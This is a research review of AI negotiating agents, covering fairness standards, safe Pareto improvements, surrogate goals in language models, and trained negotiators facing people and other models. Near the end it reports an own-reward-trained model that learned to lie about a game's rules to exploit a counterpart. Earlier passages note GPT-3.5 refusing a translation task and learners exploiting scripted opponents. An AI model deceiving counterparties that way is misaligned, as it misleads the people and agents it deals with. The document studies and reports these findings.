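The scores in the new Coins game also depended on which agent had which standard. Two sum-maximising amTFT agents scored 0.82, and two inequity-averse ones scored 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 with one assignment of standards and 0.92 with the reverse, probably because only one assignment creates a conflict. If the disadvantaged agent wants equal earnings, it takes disagreement coins, and its partner treats this as defection and punishes it. If only the advantaged agent wants equal earnings, it would let its partner take those coins, but its partner doesn't try to.

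In the concert game, the agents failed to choose the same concert, even though neither could gain from a mismatch. amTFT responds only to defection, and it did not classify the mismatch as defection, so it could not correct it. LOLA agents had the same problem even though nobody had given them a welfare function. Separate training runs settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs often failed to choose the same one.

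The LOLA results from the new Coins game are weaker evidence. Most of the LOLA training runs in that game produced fairly equal earnings, and the researchers labelled those slightly closer to the highest total as "utilitarian". Pairs with different labels did only slightly worse than pairs with the same label. The researchers also discarded some runs, including amTFT agents that were meant to maximise the total but learned the egalitarian outcome. The large drop in cooperation therefore applies mainly to agents that had learned clearly different standards.

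Retaliation can make such a disagreement permanent. If agent 1 responds to a mismatch by always choosing Bach, agent 2 can get at most 1. If agent 2 responds by always choosing Stravinsky, agent 1 can get at most 2. If both do this, they get 0 in every round. Each agent would have cooperated perfectly with a copy of itself, so a company that tested its agent only in self-play would not discover the problem.

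### An agent that accepts several standards

Stastny and colleagues then gave amTFT a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one. The adaptive agent works as follows:

1. It picks a welfare function from its set, either at random or in order of preference, and plays by it.
2. If its counterpart's behaviour doesn't fit that function, the agent checks whether it fits a different acceptable standard.
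3. If it does, the agent picks again from its set.
4. If it doesn't, the agent treats the behaviour as defection and punishes it.

Suppose two such agents play the concert game, both accept the sum and the minimum, and both pick at random after every mismatch. They have an even chance of matching in each round, so they lose one round on average before they settle on a concert. The same is true if only one of them is flexible.

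In the concert game experiments, coordination failed only when the agents' sets of fairness standards did not overlap. Flexibility also helped in the new Coins game. The mixed pair that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when the inequity-averse agent also accepted the sum. It scored 0.91 when the sum-maximising agent also accepted inequity aversion.

The method still requires someone to list the acceptable standards in advance, and each agent has to recognise which standard the other is using. An agent that accepts the sum and the Nash product would fail against one that accepts only the minimum. Recognising the standard was easier in these experiments than it would be in practice, because every agent knew the other's payoffs. A buyer that doesn't know a supplier's costs could easily mistake a fair demand for an unfair one.

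### The cost of flexibility

An agent that accepts several standards can end up playing by the one a less flexible counterpart insists on. In the concert game, suppose agent 1 accepts either only the sum or both standards, while agent 2 accepts either only the minimum or both. The table shows what they earn per round once they have settled. When both are flexible, they are equally likely to settle on either concert.

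| | Agent 2 accepts only the minimum | Agent 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 accepts only the sum** | 0 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| **Agent 1 accepts both** | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1.5 |

The companies that design these agents are now playing a form of Chicken, because each does better with a rigid agent if the other's is flexible and with a flexible agent if the other's is rigid. In one equilibrium, each company makes its agent rigid with probability 1/3, so both agents are rigid and fail to agree one time in nine. The agents average 2.67 and 1.33, less than the 3 and 1.5 that two flexible agents would earn.

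Stastny and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and exploitability. A flexible agent avoids more breakdowns, but a rigid counterpart can exploit it. They also say that widening an agent's set leaves neither side worse off. In this example, that holds when the other agent is rigid, but when the other agent is flexible, agent 1 lowers its own payoff from 4 to 3 by widening its set.

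They also proved a limit on how well two rigid agents can do. Suppose agent 2 plays its part of an equilibrium in which both agents go to Stravinsky. By the definition of equilibrium, agent 1 can then earn at most 2. If agent 1 plays its part of an equilibrium in which both go to Bach, agent 2 can earn at most 1. When these two policies meet, both limits apply, so agent 1 gets at most 2 and agent 2 at most 1, even if they can talk. Flexible agents can do better, but their policies aren't in equilibrium, because either agent could gain by becoming rigid.

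### Replacing a failed negotiation

Agents don't have to agree on a standard of fairness if they can agree on something better than a breakdown. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced this idea in 2022 as a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents play that leaves every agent at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with, and sometimes makes at least one better off. For example, two countries about to fight over territory could avoid the damage of a war by holding a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it had of winning the war.

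In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, people delegate a game to representatives and jointly agree to change the representatives' goals. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) asked when agents would choose such a change individually. They used a *program game*, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action.

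Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a single round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program could cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. With Baumann's payoffs, two copies of this program get 3 each. A player who switched to always defecting would get 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

But readable code doesn't guarantee agreement in the concert game. Suppose agent 1 thinks that agent 2 has submitted one of two programs. One always chooses Stravinsky. The other chooses Bach if agent 1's program is "always Bach", and Stravinsky otherwise. Agent 1 can get 2 for certain by submitting "always Stravinsky". "Always Bach" gets 4 if agent 2 has submitted the second program and 0 otherwise, so it is the better choice if agent 1 thinks the second program is more than 50% likely. If agent 2 has similar beliefs about agent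 1, it submits "always Stravinsky". Both then get nothing, although each has played a best reply to its beliefs.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a *renegotiation program* around each agent's original program, which they call its *default*. It works like this:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it plays its default.
2. If both can renegotiate, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
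3. It checks whether both programs would replace that outcome with the same improvement.
4. If they would, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise, it does what its default would have done.

The agents' opening demands stay the same. If agent 2's default is to concede, agent 1 still gets its 4. Renegotiation changes the result only when the defaults would have led to an inefficient outcome and both programs accept the same replacement.

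### The Pareto meet minimum

The agents can have the same disagreement again when they choose an outcome to replace a mismatch. For example, agent 1 might accept only Bach and agent 2 only Stravinsky. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the *SPI selection problem*, and DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution.

The *Pareto meet minimum* gives, for each agent, the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto-efficient outcome. In the concert game, the efficient outcomes are the two concerts and any lottery between them. Agent 1 gets at least 2 in all of these and agent 2 gets at least 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (2, 1). This is also the most that the two rigid agents in the previous section could get.

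The agents could achieve (2, 1) with a lottery over three equally likely outcomes: both choose Bach, both choose Stravinsky, or they choose different concerts. This is inefficient because they get nothing a third of the time, but both do better than if they always chose different concerts.

To find a replacement, each program submits a set of outcomes that it would accept. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The argument that both agents will accept (2, 1) goes as follows:

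1. Suppose the agents would otherwise get (0, 0). Agent 1 considers also accepting every outcome that gives agent 2 exactly 1 and itself between 2 and 4.
2. If agent 2 accepts none of these, nothing changes. If it accepts one, agent 1 gains at least 2.
3. Agent 2 has no reason to demand more in response, because the new outcomes give it no more than its worst efficient deal.
4. Agent 2 can reason in the same way. It accepts every outcome that gives agent 1 exactly 2 and itself between 1 and 2.
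5. Both agents now accept (2, 1), so they are guaranteed at least that much.

Agent 1 has a reason not to accept the coin toss as well. If agent 2 knew that agent 1 would accept (3, 1.5), it might refuse (4, 1) and hold out for the coin toss. The new outcomes in step 1 don't create this risk.

Each program must also be able to adjust its set after reading the other program. Suppose the agents would otherwise have renegotiated to (3, 0.75). If agent 1 always accepted (2, 1), the rule might pick (2, 1), and agent 1 would get 2 instead of 3. In this case, a program that can adjust its set would accept only new outcomes that give agent 1 at least 3.

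### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof assumes that the programs can read each other exactly, that both players know all the payoffs, and that the players submit their programs simultaneously. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a less technical account of the same result, adds that an agent must not treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose.

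The argument also requires each agent to be certain that its counterpart won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or withdraw other acceptable outcomes after seeing the new ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this plausible because such punishment would gain the counterpart nothing. But an agent trained to punish unfamiliar behaviour might do it anyway, much like the grim-trigger agent in Coins that treated harmless detours as betrayals.

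Even then, the proof shows only that accepting the new outcomes never makes an agent worse off. An agent might be equally willing to add only its favourite outcome. If both did that, one would add Bach and the other Stravinsky, and they would still fail to agree. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore add the assumption that an agent accepts more outcomes whenever it expects to lose nothing by doing so, which seems a reasonable default for a designer to choose.

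They also show that agents may end up with little more than the Pareto meet minimum, even if they renegotiate many times and both gain in every round. If each expects the other to concede almost everything by the last round, each concedes only a little at a time.

The guarantee is valuable only if a breakdown is worse than giving in completely. In the price negotiation for the machine part, each side's worst efficient deal is no better than walking away, so the guarantee adds nothing. The same is true when two agents divide 100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. By contrast, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements* describes two countries that can divide territory worth 100 or fight a war that costs each of them 50. Getting none of the territory is better than fighting, so a guarantee of 0 each would save each country 50 if negotiations broke down.

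### If a safety net changes the opening demands

A safety net can encourage agents to bargain harder, because a failed negotiation now costs them less. In the concert game, agent 1 insisted on Bach only if it thought agent 2 had more than a 50% chance of giving way. Suppose a failure now leads to (2, 1) instead of (0, 0). If agent 2 gives way with probability p, insisting gives agent 1

4p + 2(1 − p),

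which is never less than the 2 it could get by settling for Stravinsky. Agent 2 also loses nothing by insisting. If both always insist, they always end up at (2, 1), even when they would otherwise have agreed on a concert.

Suppose that without a safety net, the agents fail a share f of the time and otherwise choose each concert equally often.

| | Agent 1's average payoff | Agent 2's average payoff |
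|---|---|---|
| No safety net | 3 − 3f | 1.5 − 1.5f |
| Safety net, same demands as before | 3 − f | 1.5 − 0.5f |
| Safety net, both always insist | 2 | 1 |

If the agents' demands stay the same, the safety net helps them whenever f is above zero. If it makes both agents insist every time, it helps only when they would otherwise have failed more than a third of the time.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' theorem shows that adding the new outcomes to a given program does no harm. It doesn't rule out this change in behaviour, because a company could write a more aggressive default program if it already expects a safety net.

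The war example in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements* avoids the problem by requiring each country to bargain the same way with or without the safety net. The article also mentions unpublished work on a rule called *participation independence*, for negotiations in which one side commits first. An agent following this rule uses the default it would have used if the others had been unwilling to renegotiate, and it renegotiates only with agents that do the same. Readable code would show an agent's current default, but it may not reveal whether the company would have written a gentler one if safety nets didn't exist.

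Agents also have to make compatible commitments early enough. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni warns that AI systems or their overseers might lock in commitments that prevent safe Pareto improvements, or might weaken other parties' incentives to accept such improvements. For example, if two companies irreversibly fix their agents' demands before adding a way to renegotiate, the agents may be unable to use it.

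### If agents cannot read each other's code

Without readable code, a renegotiation program cannot complete its first step. An agent could make its opening demands harsher while claiming they were unchanged. It could also agree to a lottery and then reject the result. Even two honest agents would be tempted to break the (2, 1) agreement when the lottery assigned them different concerts, because both would gain by going to the same one.

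Even if a company published its language model's parameters, a counterpart would have no practical way to work out from them what the model would do in every negotiation. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that exact readability is an idealisation, and suggest that smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements on a blockchain, could provide some of the same ability to make conditional commitments.

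Agents can also make promises that others can check afterwards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, describe two countries disputing a shipping route. Each can announce a claim or send its navy. The countries agree to play a *token game* first, in which they write down their choices and reveal them together. They then carry out the outcome, or the lottery between outcomes, that they assigned in advance to that pair of choices. If a country broke the agreement, a court could punish it or its reputation could suffer.

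| Choices | Payoffs in the original dispute | Payoffs after the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| First sends navy, second announces | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both send navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one, plus 2. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5 for the last outcome, but their own formula gives −4, which the countries could achieve with an equal chance of joint control and war. The other improvements are possible because the countries can also make larger territorial claims. These can produce a higher total, but neither country would make them in ordinary play.

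Rescaling every payoff this way leaves the countries' incentives unchanged. In both games, sending the navy is the better choice if the chance that the other country announces is greater than 10 in 13. The (2, 1) safety net, by contrast, raised only the payoff from failure, so it made insisting more attractive.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld must still assume that players treat two games with the same structure alike. This seems reasonable for agents that calculate expected payoffs, but less certain for language models, whose choices may depend on a game's description. A token game also can't help in the concert game. Both concerts are already efficient, so their payoffs have to stay the same, and any rescaling that preserves them also leaves the payoff for a mismatch at 0.

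A simpler promise is to give up certain actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this *disarmament*. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any such promise would be a safe Pareto improvement, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Agents could still use disarmament in small games but might not be able to find the right promise in a complicated negotiation.

### A test with language models

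In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested a kind of safe Pareto improvement called a *surrogate goal*. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves a market. Bob could instruct his agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 of its own money as about the advertisements. The rival could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost. If Bob's agent refused and the rival burned the money, Bob would lose nothing.

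This leaves the bargaining position unchanged only if the agent gives in to both threats equally often. The researchers generated scenarios with OpenAI's GPT-4, then filtered and corrected them by hand to get a final set of 101. Each scenario had an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They tested three models that are now old, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and sampled 20 responses to each threat.

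They compared three main methods. The first described the surrogate goal in a prompt, and the second fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired behaviour. The third used separate prompts to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation. The prompt for the final decision therefore didn't show that the real threat was only to burn money.

Fine-tuning produced the closest match between responses to the two kinds of threat, and the three-step method came a close second. The simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate the threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 scenarios.

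Another 1,216 scenarios tested whether burning money had started to affect the models' choices even when nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed their choices by roughly 1–5%, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. A company would therefore probably prefer the three-step method, even though fine-tuning matched the threats slightly better.

The experiment shows that developers can make a language model respond similarly to two threats while changing little else. But no rival agent took part, so it doesn't show that a rival would believe in the surrogate goal or choose the harmless threat. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas real negotiators can also make counteroffers.

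Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no earlier experiments on safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) still describes the organisation's research on these improvements as conceptual. The case for using them in commercial negotiations therefore rests mainly on theory.

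## How did trained negotiators with the two aims compare?

Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) made probably the most direct comparison in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 100 negotiating agents, some to raise their own payoff and others to raise a joint measure such as the Nash product. They then paid 129 people to bargain with five agents. People earned the most when bargaining with an agent that aimed for a high Nash product, and it isn't clear that this agent earned less than the others.

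### Building a pool of best replies

Four of the five agents came out of a training loop called *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which works like this:

1. Each player starts with a pool of one strategy, such as playing at random.
2. The computer plays the strategies in the pools against each other and records their average payoffs in a table.
3. A formula uses the table to choose a mixture, which is a probability for each strategy in the pool.
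4. Each player trains a new strategy as a best reply to counterparts drawn from the mixture.
5. The new strategies join the pools, and the loop returns to step 2.

A loop of best replies can miss good deals. Suppose two players in the demand game have only two strategies in their pools, demanding 40 and demanding 60. Demanding 50 succeeds only against a counterpart that demands 40, and demanding 60 earns more against that counterpart, so the loop never adds the equal split. But if the mixture can coordinate the two players, the mixture with the largest Nash product gives equal weight to the 60/40 and 40/60 deals, and each player averages 50.

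Li and colleagues used the Nash product in two places. One is step 3, where some of their formulas give the mixture with the largest product. These formulas maximise the logarithm of the product, which is largest for the same mixture and easier to compute.

The product of the two payoffs can also be used in step 4, where the new strategy searches ahead before each move. The search estimates the counterpart's private values with a neural network, simulates 300 continuations and favours moves that lead to good results. An ordinary best-reply search scores each result by the agent's own payoff. The researchers also tried scoring by the sum of both payoffs, their product, and a value that penalises inequality. If one offer leads to 8 for the agent and 3 for the counterpart, and another leads to 6 each, a search that scores by the agent's own payoff chooses the first offer, while one that scores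 by the product chooses the second, because 36 is more than 24.

### Colored Trails

The researchers tested the choice of mixture separately in Colored Trails, a game in which players trade coloured chips that let them move across a board towards a flag. Two players each propose a trade to a third, who can accept one proposal or neither. Each player loses 25 points for every square left between it and the flag and gains 10 for every chip it has left.

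The agents didn't search ahead in this game. Formulas based on the Nash product took five of the top six places for closeness to the Pareto frontier, and the best formula finished 3 points closer than the runner-up. This is good evidence that the Nash product helps agents that train together find efficient trades, but we can't infer from it how they would do against agents they hadn't trained with.

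### Deal or No Deal with people

In *Deal or No Deal*, two players divide five to seven books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items, and these add up to 10 for the whole set. The players take turns making offers, up to ten in total, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. Because they often value different items, a good deal can give both well over 5.

Each of the 129 participants was due to play each of five agents once, in random order, and earned $0.10 per point. Another 217 people played each other. One agent had learned to pursue its own payoff by playing against itself, without any search. The researchers chose the other four from a tournament of 113 agents. Two "competitive" agents had earned the most for themselves, the "cooperative" agent had done best on joint measures, and the "fair" agent had the smallest gaps between the two sides' payoffs. The table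 gives average payoffs with 95% confidence intervals, from 547 games against agents and 483 between people.

| Agent | Agent's payoff | Person's payoff | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play learner | 6.50 (5.93–7.06) | 5.86 (5.37–6.40) | 6.18 (5.82–6.56) |
| Competitive 1 | 5.49 (4.87–6.11) | 5.14 (4.56–5.63) | 5.30 (4.93–5.76) |
| Competitive 2 | 5.54 (4.96–6.10) | 6.00 (5.49–6.55) | 5.76 (5.33–6.12) |
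| Cooperative | 6.17 (5.66–6.64) | 6.71 (6.23–7.20) | 6.44 (6.11–6.75) |
| Fair | 5.98 (5.44–6.49) | 7.39 (6.89–7.87) | 6.69 (6.34–7.01) |
| None (two people) | – | 6.93 (6.72–7.14) | 6.93 (6.72–7.14) |

The intervals for the agents' own payoffs all overlap, so no agent clearly earned more than another. The self-play learner's lead of 0.52 over the fair agent could easily be chance. Its lead of about 1 over the competitive agents is more likely to be real, because intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant.

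People's earnings depended more clearly on which agent they negotiated with. They earned more with the fair agent than with the self-play learner or either competitive agent, with no overlap between the intervals. With the cooperative agent, they earned more by this standard only in comparison with the first competitive agent. The intervals show no clear difference between the fair and cooperative agents on any measure, or between the joint result of a person and the fair agent and that of two people.

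A company that chose the fair agent over the self-play learner would therefore have given its customers about 1.5 points more per deal, while earning perhaps 0.5 points less itself and possibly no less. These results give a company no reason to choose the fair agent if it cares only about its own payoff in one-off deals.

The averages may also overstate how well some agents did, because they exclude games that ran past the 120-second limit. These were 15.2% of games against agents and 6.3% of games between people. If hard bargaining caused many of these timeouts, the table understates its drawbacks.

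### The five agents against each other

Li and colleagues also simulated games between the agents. Each row below gives one agent's average payoff against each opponent.

| | Cooperative | Fair | Self-play learner | Competitive 1 | Competitive 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 6.67 | 6.64 | 5.63 | 4.43 | 4.32 |
| **Fair** | 6.59 | 6.52 | 5.47 | 4.43 | 4.19 |
| **Self-play learner** | 7.05 | 6.96 | 4.85 | 4.98 | 5.02 |
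| **Competitive 1** | 7.19 | 6.70 | 3.75 | 4.97 | 4.66 |
| **Competitive 2** | 6.84 | 6.86 | 3.20 | 5.30 | 5.04 |

Two cooperative agents earn 6.67 each and two fair agents earn 6.52 each, while two copies of any other agent earn about 5 each. But the cooperative agent earns only 4.43 and 4.32 against the competitive agents, which earn 7.19 and 6.84.

We can treat the choice of agent as a meta-game, as Smithline and colleagues did. If everyone uses the second competitive agent, each earns 5.04 and nobody would gain by switching, though switching to the self-play learner would lower a player's payoff by only 0.02. Relative to this equilibrium, the cooperative agent loses 0.72 to exploitation when it meets the second competitive agent.

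The table also has a better equilibrium, in which about two thirds of players use the cooperative agent and one third use the self-play learner. Both agents then average 6.33, and none of the other three would do better. The cooperative agent remains part of this equilibrium because it earns 5.63 against the self-play learner, more than any other agent does. These equilibria are calculated from average payoffs alone, so sampling error could change them, especially the first.

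Agents ranked differently with people than with each other. The self-play learner earned 6.50 with people but 4.85 with its own copy. When the cooperative agent played people instead of its copy, the product of the two sides' average payoffs fell from 44.51 to 41.35, perhaps because the agent had learned conventions that only other agents shared. For the fair agent, the product rose from 42.56 to 44.23.

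### Why the contrast is not clean

All five agents were trained to raise a score given what the counterpart does. The cooperative and fair agents searched for a high Nash product, but still chose each move as the best reply to their beliefs about the counterpart. They are therefore closer to best-reply agents with a different goal than to agents that pick an efficient deal and stick to it.

The first competitive agent searched with the value that penalises inequality. Only the second competitive agent and the self-play learner pursued their own payoff alone. The researchers chose labels such as "competitive" based on how the agents had performed, not on what they aimed for.

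The agents also differed in how they trained and played. The cooperative agent trained against an equal mixture of the strategies in its pool, while the fair and competitive agents trained against equilibrium mixtures that spread probability widely. No agent in the human study used the Nash product to choose its mixture, so the study doesn't test the method that did well in Colored Trails. During play, the competitive agents drew a strategy from their pool at each decision, while the cooperative and fair agents searched for a best reply to a belief they kept updating.

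The first competitive agent is the closest match to the fair agent because both used the same type of equilibrium mixture. The fair agent earned 0.49 more for itself and 2.25 more for the people it played. Li and colleagues suggest that it adapted well because of either its broad mixture or its use of the Nash product. The mixture alone probably doesn't explain this, since the competitive agent had a similar one, but the two agents also chose moves differently, which could have mattered.

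### Learners against scripted opponents

An agent that learns only for its own payoff can become exploitative or cooperative, depending on its opponents. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to divide three issues, which the learner valued at 1, 2 and 3 and its counterpart valued at 3, 2 and 1. If they split every issue equally, each gets 3. In the Nash bargaining solution, each takes the issue it values most and they split the middle one, so each gets 4.

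Some opponents lowered their demands on a fixed schedule, whatever the learner did. Suppose an opponent concedes at a steady rate over 20 rounds. After t rounds it offers t/20 of the total, which is worth

(t/20)dᵗ

to a learner with discount factor d. This is greatest at t = −1/ln d, or about 9.5 rounds if d = 0.9. If the learner doesn't discount at all, it should wait until just before the deadline.

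Chang's learners found from experience that waiting got them better deals. Without discounting, the best version averaged 5.05 out of 6 against an opponent that conceded steadily. Given the possible deals, that left the opponent with an average of at most 2.85, well below the 4 it would have got at the Nash bargaining solution.

Chang also used two kinds of tit-for-tat opponent. The simpler one answered a concession on any issue with a proportional concession on the same issue, and the learners exploited it too. The other measured how much a concession was worth to it, then matched that amount with the offer it estimated the learner would like best. The learners reached fairer deals with this opponent. Chang reports that they sometimes did so by making threats that are not credible under classical theory.

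The negotiators were small networks facing scripted opponents with one set of values, so the results may not hold more widely. But the results suggest that a company can't predict how a negotiator trained to maximize its own payoff will behave without knowing which opponents it trained against.

### Language models rewarded for their own payoff

Training a language model on its own payoff often makes it a tougher bargainer, but the other side doesn't always lose as much as the model gains. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, as sellers negotiating contracts with 7 to 10 issues. The reward was the seller's own payoff, from 0 to 1, or −0.3 if there was no deal, with small penalties for badly formatted or overlong negotiations. The sellers trained against two OpenAI models and then faced two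 new buyers, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

Training raised the scores of the two largest sellers by 0.063 and 0.078. When a seller closed a deal both before and after training, the buyer's loss was 88% and 93% as large as the seller's gain, so training mostly moved value from the buyer to the seller.

Tabacof and Joglekar then tripled the *learning rate*, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. The two sellers gained about as much as before, but the buyers lost only about half as much as the sellers gained, and the joint payoff rose by about 0.04. The reward was the same, so it alone didn't determine how much the buyers lost. But they trained each seller only once at each rate, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

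The two sellers trained at the higher rate also opened more boldly. After training, they named specific terms in their first message in 77% and nearly 100% of negotiations, up from 2% and 26%. The final deals were worth about 0.13 less to them than these opening terms. Tabacof and Joglekar could not tell whether the bolder openings caused the gains.

An even higher rate, tried only on the smallest model, produced a seller that gained mainly against the OpenAI buyer. The seller had trained only with OpenAI models, so companies should test negotiators against models from several developers.

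Own-payoff training can also fail to make a model tougher. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 to imitate another model's negotiations. After this training, the smaller model's share of the surplus as a buyer against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 22.4% to 40.8%, but it closed fewer deals. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a reward that included the model's share of the surplus. The deal rate recovered, but the share fell to 20.4%.

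The reward design explains this. Part of the reward was for correct formatting and consistent offers, and the rest was for surplus. The model got no surplus reward for either walking away or accepting a deal at a loss, so it had little reason to refuse a bad deal and learned to agree too readily. When no profitable deal was possible, the smaller model as a seller still made a losing deal with GPT-4.1 in 4% of cases, compared with 0.5% after imitation alone. A reward that subtracted actual losses would be closer to the best-reply rule.

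A model can also become firmer without becoming rude. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small language models with reinforcement learning and found that they rejected offers more actively after training. In a job-interview game, the share of messages with firm language such as "final offer" rose from 2% to 43%, but the models generally remained courteous.

The strategy may also depend on when training stops. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer rewarded for economic surplus and for respecting its constraints went through four phases of strategy. A researcher who stopped training in an early phase might reach a different conclusion about which strategy this reward produces.

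### Training language models to resist exploitation

None of the negotiation studies above shows what happens when both language models keep learning. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* trained models against copies of themselves and found that training models to maximize their own payoff leads to greedy play. One of its games, Trust-and-Split, shows how much both sides can lose.

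In each round, two players divide ten coins. One values each coin at 10 and the other at 1. Who values the coins more depends on each player's private hand of rock, paper or scissors, so they have to exchange messages to find out. Then each proposes how many coins to take. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the players get coins in proportion to what they asked for.

The best joint plan gives every coin to the player who values them more, for a combined payoff of 100 per round, or 50 each on average. But asking for more coins never lowers a player's own payoff in that round. If both ask for all ten, each gets five, and the combined payoff is 50 + 5 = 55, or 27.5 each on average.

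The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models in three ways. Some models learned from their own reward, some from the sum of both players' rewards, and some through advantage alignment, the opponent-shaping method described earlier. The table shows average payoffs over eight training runs for each method.

| Training | With a copy of itself | Against the own-reward agent | Own-reward agent's payoff |
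|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of rewards achieved almost all the possible gain with each other but lost 10 points to exploitation against the agent trained on its own reward. Agents trained with advantage alignment lost about 8 points in self-play but only 1.3 to exploitation. They also took some advantage of agents trained on the sum, earning 44.9 to their 37.1.

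This comparison isolates the effect of the objective better than the human study did. When the researchers removed only the part of the method that accounts for the counterpart, every run ended in greedy play. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat reciprocated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it didn't cooperate robustly in Trust-and-Split or in a similar game without messages.

The researchers also trained new own-reward agents against fixed opponents. Against OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to lie about the rules. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-oss-120B accepted this. Against agents trained with advantage alignment, the new agent found no such weakness and learned to cooperate.

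The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight advantage-alignment runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text. Training requires access to the counterpart's rewards, although the finished agent doesn't need them. A company could therefore train an agent against copies of itself and use it against outsiders, as long as it tested the agent from each run and discarded the greedy ones.

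## Do friendly or hard-bargaining language-model agents get better deals?

In the largest competition between negotiating language-model agents, friendly agents earned more on average than less friendly ones because more of their negotiations ended in a deal. When they reached a deal, they tended to get slightly worse terms.

### A tournament of 180,000 negotiations

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) modelled the competition in *Advancing AI Negotiations* on Axelrod's tournaments. They asked people around the world to write prompts for a negotiating agent, then ran every agent against every other. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each pair met twice per scenario so that each agent played both roles. The two rounds included 180,098 negotiations.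 PNAS published the study in 2026.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers told the model to pretend it knew nothing about negotiation and to take its whole strategy from the participant's prompt. Differences between agents should therefore come mainly from the participants' prompts.

In the price scenarios, an agent's payoff was the difference between the agreed price and the price of its alternative. The seller of the chair could get $40 from a store and the buyer could get a similar chair for $120, so any price in between benefited both. In the contract scenarios, each agent could earn up to 3,500 points by trading concessions on several issues, and got 500 if the talks failed. Agents also rated their satisfaction with the outcome, the process and their counterpart.

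To measure style, the researchers had a larger OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth and on dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and advocating for one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers scored a fifth of the prompts by hand and largely agreed with the model's scores.

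The table uses their regressions to compare agents whose scores differ by 50 points. "No clear effect" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Scenario | Share ending in a deal | 50 points warmer: payoff over all negotiations | 50 points warmer: payoff when there was a deal | 50 points more dominant: payoff over all negotiations | 50 points more dominant: payoff when there was a deal |
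|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | +$6 | −$6 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chair | 68% | +$3 | No clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | 69% | +112 points | −33 points | No clear effect | +28 points |
| Rental | 63% | +226 points | −90 points | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Warmer agents reached significantly more deals in every scenario, which may partly explain why their completed deals had worse terms. If a warm agent reaches a deal with a stubborn counterpart where a cold agent would have failed, that deal lowers the warm agent's average even though it is better than no deal.

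More dominant agents did not reach significantly fewer deals in the main analysis. In a second analysis that also accounted for the counterpart's style, agents reached fewer deals with dominant counterparts, but only in the table scenario. So dominance seems to have hurt the chances of a deal less than a lack of warmth did.

Warmth was also associated with more joint value in the two contract scenarios, almost entirely because warmer agents reached more deals. A completed employment contract was worth about 4,300 points to the two sides combined, whichever agents negotiated it, while a failed negotiation was worth 1,000. Among completed contracts, warmth made no clear difference to joint value.

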